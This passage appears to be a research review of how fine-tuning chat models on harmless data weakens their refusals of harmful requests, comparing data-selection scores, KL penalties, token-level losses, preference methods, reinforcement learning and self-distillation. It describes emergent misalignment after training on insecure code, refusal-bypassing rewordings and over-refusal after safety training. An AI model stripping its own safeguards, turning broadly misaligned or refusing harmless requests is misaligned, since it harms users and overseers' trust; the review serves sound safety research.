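They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to be safer, and recorded how the weights changed in each. During fine-tuning on harmless data, the weights moved steadily in the direction of the harmful copy and hardly at all along the direction of the safer one. Safety declined unevenly. For Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. The toy model predicted such a delay.

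The label "harmful direction" may be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained the harmful copy with SFT and the safe one with DPO. Any SFT run might move the weights in some of the same ways, for example by changing the style of responses. To rule this out, they would also need to measure movement towards a copy trained with SFT on other harmless data.

The score of an example is higher when its update points more towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one. To test the scores, they formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-risk to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each with LoRA. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses to a set of harmful questions. The table gives the percentage it flagged, using one of their two harmful datasets to compute the scores:

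| Starting model | Dataset | Highest risk | 2 | 3 | 4 | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
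| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

These differences are very large for sets of the same size from the same dataset. The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 settings across both versions of the score, but in only one of six with the 2024 gradient ranking. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the group that the gradient ranking placed as riskiest had a rate of 3.5%, while the group it placed as safest had a rate of 15.6%.

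The figure of 10 out of 12 is probably too favourable. The scores depend on which state of the model the researchers use to compute them, and Wang and colleagues sometimes rejected their first choice of state because its scores didn't predict the damage consistently. They therefore tuned the method partly on the results it was meant to predict, so it needs a test on new datasets with the state fixed in advance.

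Their tests on other models are somewhat reassuring, because the riskiest group still led to more harmful answers than the safest when the scores came from a different model. With scores from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B answered 28.9% of harmful questions after training on the riskiest group and 2.0% after training on the safest. For Llama 3.1, also with another model's scores, the rates were 79.6% and 28.0%. So a developer who trained only on the group rated safest using another model's scores could still get a model that answers more than a quarter of harmful questions.

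A much simpler method separated the riskiest and safest groups almost as well. Wang and colleagues used an existing safety model to rate how safe each example's text looked. The gap between the two groups averaged 44 points with these ratings and 50 points with the new scores. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the group rated least safe gave a rate of 59.8%, and none of the other four groups exceeded 15%.

This suggests that part of the damage from "harmless" datasets comes from examples that aren't entirely harmless. Alpaca and Dolly are large general collections, and a keyword search won't catch every doubtful answer. Such examples can't explain all of the damage, though. Rewriting ordinary answers as lists was enough to weaken refusals, and Llama 3.1 had rates of 19% to 43% after training on the better-rated groups from Dolly.

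### Is it enough to leave out the worst examples?

Guo and colleagues tested this by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used two methods to rank Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients seemed to conflict with safety. One measured similarity to harmful examples, and the other looked for outliers. For each ranking, they trained on the 100 examples with the least conflict and compared the results with training on 100 random examples.

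| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, by similarity | Least conflict, by outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Selecting supposedly safer examples usually reduced the loss of refusals, but the model still fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests in every case. In one comparison, the selected examples lowered refusals more than random ones did. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples worsen the loss but aren't necessary for it, because the general drift of the weights is enough to cause it.

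The numbers support this for the examples and settings they used. It is less certain that the examples were really low in conflict. As they describe it, the similarity ranking compares each example only with harmful answers. He and colleagues had found that such a one-sided ranking didn't work. The Alpaca examples it ranked lowest took Llama 2 to 53.1%, slightly more than the 46.6% from those it ranked highest. The lowest-ranked examples became much safer, at 3.8%, only when the ranking also took safe responses into account.

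The outlier ranking was also unreliable in tests by Wang and colleagues, where it put the five groups in the wrong order in all six settings. Neither ranking produced a safe set of 100 examples in the experiment, but because both are unreliable, such a set may still exist.

Training settings also matter. In the 2026 scoring study, which used LoRA, the groups rated safest gave rates below 5% with the version of the score in the table, and up to 13.8% with the version based on the other harmful dataset. A similar test with full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, at a tenth of the learning rate that Guo and colleagues used, gave 10.7% for the riskiest group and 2.6% for the safest. Nobody has yet tested the newer scores under Guo and colleagues' harsher settings. For now, the results suggest that careful selection can greatly reduce the damage to refusals when settings are mild, but that harsh settings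 can weaken refusals even with data that looks low-risk.

### Narrowly flawed answers

All these datasets are meant to contain good answers to harmless requests. Other datasets pair ordinary-looking requests with answers that are bad in one specific way. Betley and colleagues studied this case in 2025 and used the term "emergent misalignment" for the broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow fault.

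*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which chat models were fine-tuned on programming conversations where the assistant's code contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

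The broad misconduct didn't appear when the researchers trained on secure code, so training on programming was not enough to cause it. It also didn't appear when the conversations presented the insecure code as educational, so the effect of insecure code depended on whether the context gave a legitimate reason for it.

Emergent misalignment differs from lost refusals, in which a model gives harmful help when asked. A model with emergent misalignment can behave badly even in response to an innocent question. Testing with a list of harmful requests such as HEx-PHI would not detect this, because the list contains no innocent questions. Similarly, the absence of broad misconduct after training on secure code doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

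The two failures may still have related causes. Guo and colleagues cite *Re-Emergent Misalignment* for the idea that narrow fine-tuning damages safety when it interferes with internal dimensions that the model also uses for other behaviour. This resembles the argument about shared weights, but it doesn't by itself explain why training on insecure code would lead to general misconduct, while training on harmless lists would make the model refuse less often.

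### What can a developer learn from the dataset?

A developer can find several warning signs by reading the dataset. If most answers are lists or only a few words long, training will strongly change how the model opens its responses. If the examples are nearly identical in form, their effects are more likely to add up. The developer can also run a safety model over the examples and read the worst-rated ones. This takes little effort and would have found much of the riskiest material in Alpaca and Dolly. Answers containing code or advice should be checked for correctness as well as politeness, because a filter for toxic language wouldn't detect a security flaw.

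Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to give ordinary answers to harmless prompts it initially refuses can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Such prompts can easily turn up in real data from medicine or computer security, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. To see how common they are, a developer has to run the starting model on the training prompts and count its refusals.

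A developer can't tell by inspecting the data how similar it is to the original safety training, unless the company that made the model measures this or publishes its data. The developer also can't usefully estimate the final harmful-compliance rate by inspection. After fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples, the rate was 13% for one chat model and 34% for another, and it varied widely between runs even for a single model.

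Removing suspicious examples may also remove those the model needs to learn the task. A mathematics tutor has to be trained on mathematics, and a recipe assistant on lists. He et al. found that training on the least damaging GSM8K examples gave almost the same accuracy as training on random ones (19.2% compared with 21.0%). But the starting model already scored 18.4%, so neither set taught it much, and training on the safer set still left a harmful-compliance rate of 19.4%.

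## Do other training objectives keep refusals better?

A developer who needs every example in the dataset can still change the loss or the source of the example responses. The table lists the plain loss and the main alternatives, each for a single prompt. The model in training is p, the starting model is p₀, y⁺ is a preferred response, and y⁻ is a rejected one.

| Objective | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT | −log p(y) |
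| KL penalty | −log p(y) + λ KL(p‖p₀) |
| First-token restraint | −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log sigmoid(βₜ log [p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ)]) |
| Token-level safety weighting | Token losses weighted by a safety score, plus a KL divergence |
| DPO | −log sigmoid(β [log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]) |
| ORPO | −log p(y⁺) − λ log sigmoid(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)) |
| Reinforcement learning | −(average reward) + β KL(p‖p₀), with y sampled from p |
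| SFT on the model's own responses | −log p(y), with y sampled from the model |

If the data contains no harmful requests, none of these losses has a term that rewards refusing them. The losses can preserve refusals only by limiting how the model changes while it learns the task.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The KL penalty raises the loss when the model's predictions on the training prompts move away from the starting model's, and its weight, λ, sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the starting model gives the target a probability of 0.01. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when the target's probability is about 0.28, so the model only partly learns the example. With λ = 0.001, the loss is lowest when that probability is practically 1, as in plain SFT.

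Even a large penalty has two weaknesses. The divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the first update is the same as in plain SFT. In the Llama 2 runs on SQL queries and chat summaries, most of the damage came within the first 10 updates. The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the dataset, so it can preserve the model's answers to harmless prompts while its refusals still change.

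The KL penalty adds a modest amount of computation, since the software also has to run the starting model on every training example. With LoRA, it can do this by switching off the added weights, without keeping a second copy of the model. How much the penalty reduces task performance depends on λ, which the developer has to tune. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) varies the weights of the task loss and the KL penalty for two chat models of about 3 billion parameters and measures harmful compliance on HEx-PHI for each combination. Its own method adapts the strength of the regularisation during training.

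### Restraining the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues designed their 2024 loss around the idea that refusals depend on the opening words. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient for each token, multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

where rₜ is p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ), the factor by which training has changed the token's probability. The weight shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the starting model, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. For a token that has become ten times more likely, the weight is 0.89 with β = 0.1, 0.48 with β = 0.5 and 0.02 with β = 2.

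They set the strength of the restraint to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, so training after the fifth token is close to plain SFT.

The table gives harmful-compliance rates on HEx-PHI and task scores, averaged over three runs. The task score is accuracy for GSM8K and word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-1) for the other two datasets.

| Model | Dataset | Harmful compliance, plain SFT | Harmful compliance, restrained | Task score, plain SFT | Task score, restrained |
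|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| | SQL queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| | GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B chat model | Samsum | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| | SQL queries | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| | GSM8K | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Learning-rate warm-up probably accounts for most of the excellent Llama results. The new loss improves on the rates of plain SFT with warm-up by less than one percentage point per dataset, or at most three of the 330 requests. Without warm-up, the new loss barely helped on Samsum. This may be because every r in the formula is 1 at the first update, so every weight is also 1, and the loss begins to restrain training only after the probabilities have moved.

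For Llama on GSM8K, the restrained loss also lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. The Gemma model lost almost no refusals with plain SFT, so its results are weak evidence of how well the restraint works. Warm-up is therefore the better first option for a developer with harmless data, since it needs no new loss. The restrained loss takes little extra compute, though, because the training examples don't change and the software can calculate the starting model's probability for each target token once, before training.

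### Weighting tokens by safety

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, vary the loss along the response according to its content. They use a guardrail model, which is a classifier trained to detect unsafe text, to give each token a score that estimates whether the response is safe up to that point. They use these scores in a loss that combines the usual log-likelihood term with a KL divergence, so that the model learns from the safe parts of a response while the unsafe parts are suppressed.

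*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* contrasts this with filters that accept or reject a whole example, which can miss a response that is only partly unsafe. Peng and colleagues report large gains over both filtering and the first-token loss, but their test used deliberately harmful training data.

Those gains probably don't carry over to harmless data. If the guardrail model scores every token of a recipe or an SQL query as safe, the weighting suppresses nothing, and training is much like plain SFT apart from any effect the KL term still has. The method might still help with Alpaca or Dolly, where a few answers are doubtful. It requires running a guardrail model over partial responses throughout the dataset.

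*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead works on the model's hidden states, with an objective meant to preserve "refusal geometry", the internal structure that the paper links to refusing. The paper tests it on harmless data by training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. It reports that ordinary LoRA weakened safety substantially, and that the new objective preserved much more of it with competitive accuracy. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GSM8K with LoRA, the rate of flagged responses rose by less than 2 points, so the amount of damage to prevent depends heavily on the settings and the test.

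### Preference losses and their missing anchor

DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) train on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO depends only on the gap between the two, so its loss can fall while both become less likely. Suppose their log-probabilities both start at −10, and the preferred response ends at −12 and the rejected one at −20. The gap has grown from 0 to 8, which lowers the DPO loss even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred response. ORPO adds the plain SFT loss on the preferred response, which would rise in this example.

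Both methods need a rejected response for every prompt, which takes extra work and changes what the model can learn. If the rejected responses are unsafe, the data contains direct information about safety, even when the preferred responses are the same harmless answers that SFT would use.

### Six objectives on the same tasks

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares plain SFT, DPO, ORPO and a KL penalty with two methods that change the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token such as "safe" before each prompt, during both training and use. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts include an added instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour. The model may then link the behaviour to the instruction and not show it when the instruction is absent.

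They trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and stopped each run after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. At about 200 tokens per example, that is roughly 125 to 4,000 examples. The four datasets covered school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. To test safety, they used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, reworded in five ways known to get past refusals. The rates therefore measure how well refusals hold up against these rewordings, and may differ from the rates for plain requests.

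They report that the six methods were about equally safe at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but that SFT and DPO worsened fastest at larger budgets. The table shows the percentage of reworded requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled after training with each method, averaged over all budgets.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
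| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

These averages don't fit the reported trend. If the methods were equal at small budgets and SFT was the worst at large ones, SFT should have one of the highest averages on GSM8K. Instead, it has the second lowest, and the KL penalty has the highest. The 95% intervals for SFT (8.5 ± 1.2) and the KL penalty (11.5 ± 1.6) don't overlap. The mismatch may be because the graph with the clearest separation covers only one of the five rewordings, while the table covers all of them. On the other three datasets, the methods differ by at most 1.6 points, which is within the uncertainty.

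The KL result is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, because the weight was only 0.001. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward moving away from the starting model. This may be a misprint, since Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the term as a constraint and report that the KL-trained model learned the task more conservatively. A run with a weight between 0.01 and 1 would be a much better test.

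ORPO has the best average on GSM8K, but Vennemeyer and colleagues trained it on more data than SFT. They included unsafe responses among the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, and SFT didn't use these. The extra data can't fully explain ORPO's advantage, since DPO also used it and did no better than SFT, but the advantage could still depend on it. A fairer comparison would add safe responses to the same prompts to the SFT data, which amounts to mixing in refusal examples.

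ORPO also learned the task less well. At 800,000 tokens, its GSM8K accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, and its harmful-compliance rate was 8.7%, compared with 9.3%. For most developers, reducing harmful compliance by 0.6 points isn't worth losing 13.5 points of accuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data and keeps accuracy close to SFT's. But inoculation prompting had a higher average harmful-compliance rate than SFT on both GSM8K and the engineering questions, so the evidence for their recommendation is weak.

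The objectives ranked differently in a separate test, in which Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions designed to detect manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits. Agreement with these traits rose after long training with SFT or inoculation prompting, but not measurably with ORPO or the KL penalty. An objective can therefore limit one kind of change but not another, so a developer who wants to keep refusals has to measure refusals.

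### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In the kind of reinforcement learning (RL) that matters here, the developer has prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and software gives a reward of 1 to correct ones and 0 to the rest. The gradients of SFT and RL come from similar expressions:

SFT: −average of log p(y), with y from the dataset

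RL: −average of A(y) log p(y), with y sampled from the current model

The advantage, A(y), measures how good the response was compared with others to the same prompt. If A is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this kind of RL is SFT on the model's own correct responses, with new responses sampled as the model changes. Data sampled this way is called on-policy.

A small example shows why the source of the responses matters. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Training only on the model's own correct responses leads to probabilities of 0.857, 0.143 and 0, with a KL divergence from the starting model, KL(p‖p₀), of 0.357. If every example in an SFT dataset uses answer B, training leads towards 0, 1 and 0, with a divergence of 2.303. Both models always answer correctly, but the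 SFT model is much further from the starting model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this difference explains why RL damages old abilities less. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with RL or SFT, using the same prompts but different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. They measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU and a programming test. As the new skill improved, these scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

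The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. They took a small image network already trained to recognise digits and clothes, and trained it further to classify digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many different ways. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothes.

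The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p₀‖p), the divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task. A quadratic curve through the results explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights moved did much worse, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. The fit with KL divergence was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71), and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates.

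Two further experiments with the image network suggest that the divergence matters more than the algorithm. In the first, the researchers worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. On the chemistry task, they compared four methods to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of learning on wrong answers. The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers, while both methods with fixed data caused more.

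They also prove, for a simplified setting, that on-policy training ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL(p‖p₀). The best predictor of forgetting was the reverse divergence, KL(p₀‖p), but the difference probably matters little here, since KL(p‖p₀) predicted forgetting almost as well in the image network (R² = 0.93).

### Does the same hold for refusals?

None of the six benchmarks tested whether the models refuse harmful requests, and a small divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that they do. In the toy model with two weights, for example, the harm weight affects only harmful prompts, so it can change without affecting this divergence. Experiments are needed to find out whether refusals follow the same rule as other abilities.

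In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison that included safety. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The SFT examples were correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The RL method was GRPO, which computes each response's advantage from a group of responses to the same prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on five others, two of which were safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

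| Starting model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL clearly preserved more overall than SFT, but the average doesn't show the safety scores separately. Safety probably fell when Llama was trained on MMLU with SFT, because if both safety scores had held steady, the other three would have had to fall by 64 points on average. For RL, an average drop near zero could still include a loss of safety offset by a gain elsewhere.

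The SFT runs may also have used a learning rate high enough to add to the forgetting. The default in the comparison of SFT settings was 10⁻⁴. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but SFT then didn't reach the same task score, even with more epochs. On instruction following, SFT also gained more than RL, so the two methods weren't compared at the same skill level.

Chen and colleagues dispute the link that *RL's Razor* draws between KL divergence and forgetting, which did not always hold in their experiments. Removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They agree that on-policy data is the main reason RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

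Chen and colleagues also explain why this result isn't obvious. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, while RL minimises it in the other direction, which lets the model concentrate on one good kind of response. This could make RL lose more old behaviour than SFT, and it did in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve. To cover 90% of the new behaviour, RL lost 70% of the old and SFT lost 64%. When the model was a mixture of two bell curves, RL moved one onto the new behaviour and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old behaviour and lost 12% of it. They argue that real language models resemble the mixture, though a simulation with two curves can't establish that.

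### Harmful answers after reinforcement learning

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, measured harmful answers directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with RL on mathematics and compared them with RL and SFT models that other groups had released. A classifier judged the responses to five sets of harmful requests. The largest set has 1,000 requests from BeaverTails:

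| Starting model | Further training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 14.3% |
| | RL on mathematics | 17.1% |
| | RL on programming (CodeR1) | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 9.9% |
| | RL on mathematics | 15.7% |
| | SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| | SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that RL maintains safety. Averaged over all their RL models and request sets, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points, while it rose by almost 25 points for the two SFT models. But the RL average includes models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before training. Drops to 38.0% in one run and 52.6% in another lowered the average. The 32-billion-parameter RL run is more relevant to a developer who starts from a finished chat model. Its rate on BeaverTails rose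 from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too large a rise to dismiss as noise, although its rates on the four smaller sets changed by 2.5 points or less.

The comparison with SFT has a serious weakness, because the SFT and RL models differed in training method, dataset and response length. Other groups trained the SFT models on their own data, with responses that contain long reasoning, while the RL models trained on different prompts and wrote their own responses. The researchers also tested every model with an instruction to think step by step and no system prompt, which was the format they used in their own RL training. The SFT models could have done worse partly because this format was unfamiliar.

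Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that RL preserves safety when success at the task is statistically independent of safety. In their theory, the best model gives each type of response a probability proportional to

p₀(response) × exp(success rate / β)

When no response to a harmful prompt is rewarded, the success rate is zero for every type of response. The exponential is then 1, and the best model answers that prompt exactly as the starting model did. But the theory treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the shared weights through which training on harmless data can weaken refusals. The proof shows only that the RL objective doesn't require the model to lose refusals, which is also true of plain SFT on harmless data.

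RL takes more computation than SFT because the model writes new responses throughout training. It also needs a task with answers that software can check, such as arithmetic or code. It is much harder to check automatically whether a customer-service assistant's replies are polite and complete. Models can also learn slowly with RL. When Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, Llama gained only 7.5 points on Countdown, compared with 60.4 for GRPO and 25.5 for SFT.

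### Training on the model's own responses

If on-policy data explains most of RL's advantage, a developer might get a similar benefit from SFT on the model's own responses. Chen and colleagues sampled responses once from the starting model and trained on the correct ones, but the models still forgot a lot. After training changes the model, those responses are no longer on-policy.

Sampling new responses at the start of every epoch worked much better. For two Qwen models trained on instruction following or MMLU, this matched or beat the task accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting compared with RL. It is more efficient than RL because it can generate all the responses for an epoch at once. It still needs a way to recognise correct responses, and it can't teach an answer that the model never produces.

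*MIXSD* handles that last problem by giving the model the correct answer while it generates the training text. Two copies of the starting model predict each token, one with the answer in its prompt and one without. The method takes the token from the copy without the answer with probability λ, and from the other copy otherwise. It then trains on the resulting text with the plain loss. With λ = 0.5, Qwen3-8B recalled 97% of the new facts and kept its full average score on the five ability tests. With λ = 0.7, which stays closer to the starting model, recall dropped to 73%.

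The same experiments show that on-policy training doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, at least in a small model that is learning unfamiliar facts. *MIXSD* also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes a response and a copy of the model that has seen the answer supplies target probabilities for every token. Even with eight responses per prompt, this left Qwen3-1.7B with an average ability score of 5.1, compared with 14.3 after plain SFT. For the two larger models, it did better than SFT.

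Researchers have measured refusals under self-distillation mainly when training models to refuse. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that SFT does not reliably make reasoning models safer. SFT on the same safety data raised one model's safety score by 0.39 and another's by only 0.02, and it often reduced reasoning ability. The paper proposes RL instead.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-distillation with SFT on responses the model had written in advance. In self-distillation, the model answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model reads the same answer with an additional instruction. The instruction steers the copy towards refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every token. The model in training never sees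 the instruction, so it has to learn to behave this way without it.

They tested five reasoning models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests, over-refusal and reasoning. Self-distillation balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT, with the largest gains in the smallest models: 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-0.6B, the frozen copy's predictions differed most from the untrained model's over the first 10 tokens of a response and much less after about 30, which is consistent with the first-token account. SFT, which weights every token equally in the loss, left more of this early difference in place than self-distillation did.

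This comparison is better controlled than the one between RL and other groups' SFT models, because Fu and colleagues used the same starting models, the same source of prompts and full fine-tuning throughout. But their method still changes two things at once, since it samples responses during training and learns from the copy's full set of probabilities, not only from the token in the response. They also searched 30 candidate instructions for the one that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one, and a weaker instruction gave worse results. The gain could therefore come partly from a better teacher. Self-distillation also requires sampling and a second model's predictions throughout training.

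Their models learned to refuse from data that included harmful requests, so we can't tell from the result whether self-distillation on recipes or SQL queries would preserve refusals that a model already has. To find out, researchers could train one chat model on the same harmless prompts with plain SFT, RL and self-distillation, stop each run at the same task accuracy, and report refusals separately from other abilities. The SFT runs should include warm-up and a low learning rate, since those settings alone removed much of the damage in earlier experiments.

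## What can a developer do to keep or restore refusals?

A developer can keep or restore refusals without changing the log-likelihood loss. They can add refusals to the training data, briefly retrain the finished model, change the prompt that surrounds users' requests, or start from a model that learned to refuse earlier in its training. In experiments, all four methods have made models comply with harmful requests less often. It's less clear how much they also increase refusals of harmless requests, because most of the experiments didn't measure that.

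### Mixing refusals into the task data

When the fine-tuning data is all harmless, the loss has no term for refusals. A developer can add one by including harmful requests paired with refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca plus examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset, then testing the model on HEx-PHI.

| Refusal examples added | Harmful-compliance rate | Requests fulfilled, out of 330 |
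|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 5.5% | 18 |
| 0 | 31.8% | 105 |
| 250 | 21.8% | 72 |
| 500 | 19.7% | 65 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 73 |

The first 250 examples, about 0.5% of the dataset, undid more than a third of the damage. Adding more made little difference, and the difference of eight requests between 500 and 1,000 examples could be chance. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rate stayed well above 5.5% because OpenAI had taught the original refusals with RLHF, while the added examples were taught with SFT alone. The added examples may also not have covered some of the topics HEx-PHI tests, such as political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The experiment didn't measure whether the added refusals made the model less useful.

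Mixing worked much better in a later test, at least on familiar kinds of request. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for six epochs on GSM8K and added one pass through 2,483 refusal examples from the same safety dataset. They tested the model on DirectHarm4, their list of 400 direct requests in four categories where fine-tuned models often fail, and on 100 harmful requests they wrote to resemble GSM8K word problems. The table gives harmful-compliance rates from single runs that used the same prompt format in training and testing.

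| Prompt format | Direct requests, GSM8K only | Direct requests, refusals added | Maths-style requests, GSM8K only | Maths-style requests, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 11.0% | 0.25% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca | 46.4% | 1.25% | 41% | 13% |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | 15.75% | 2.5% | 38% | 12% |

The added refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but the model still answered 12% to 14% of the maths-style ones, compared with at most 4% for the starting model. Lyu and colleagues point out that most of the training refusals respond to a single direct sentence, just like the requests in DirectHarm4, so results on that list overstate how well mixing works. The maths-style list is also limited, because all 100 prompts lead to the same kind of harmful request. Still, a maths tutor will mostly receive prompts that look like maths problems, so a developer should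 write some of the refusal examples in the style of the task.

Mixing the two kinds of training example did not visibly reduce maths performance. With the safety prompt, the model trained on both scored 34.3% on GSM8K, compared with 33.5% for models trained on GSM8K alone.

### How many harmless requests does the model then refuse?

Training a model to refuse can cause severe over-refusal. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general lists of harmful requests, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, which tests on harmful requests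 alone would not have shown.

This is an extreme case, because the training set had about 40,000 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts with helpful answers. Qwen3-8B then refused 15.2% of the safe XSTest prompts when the answers came from an outside source, but only 5.2% when it had written the answers itself and a checking model had confirmed that they were real answers.

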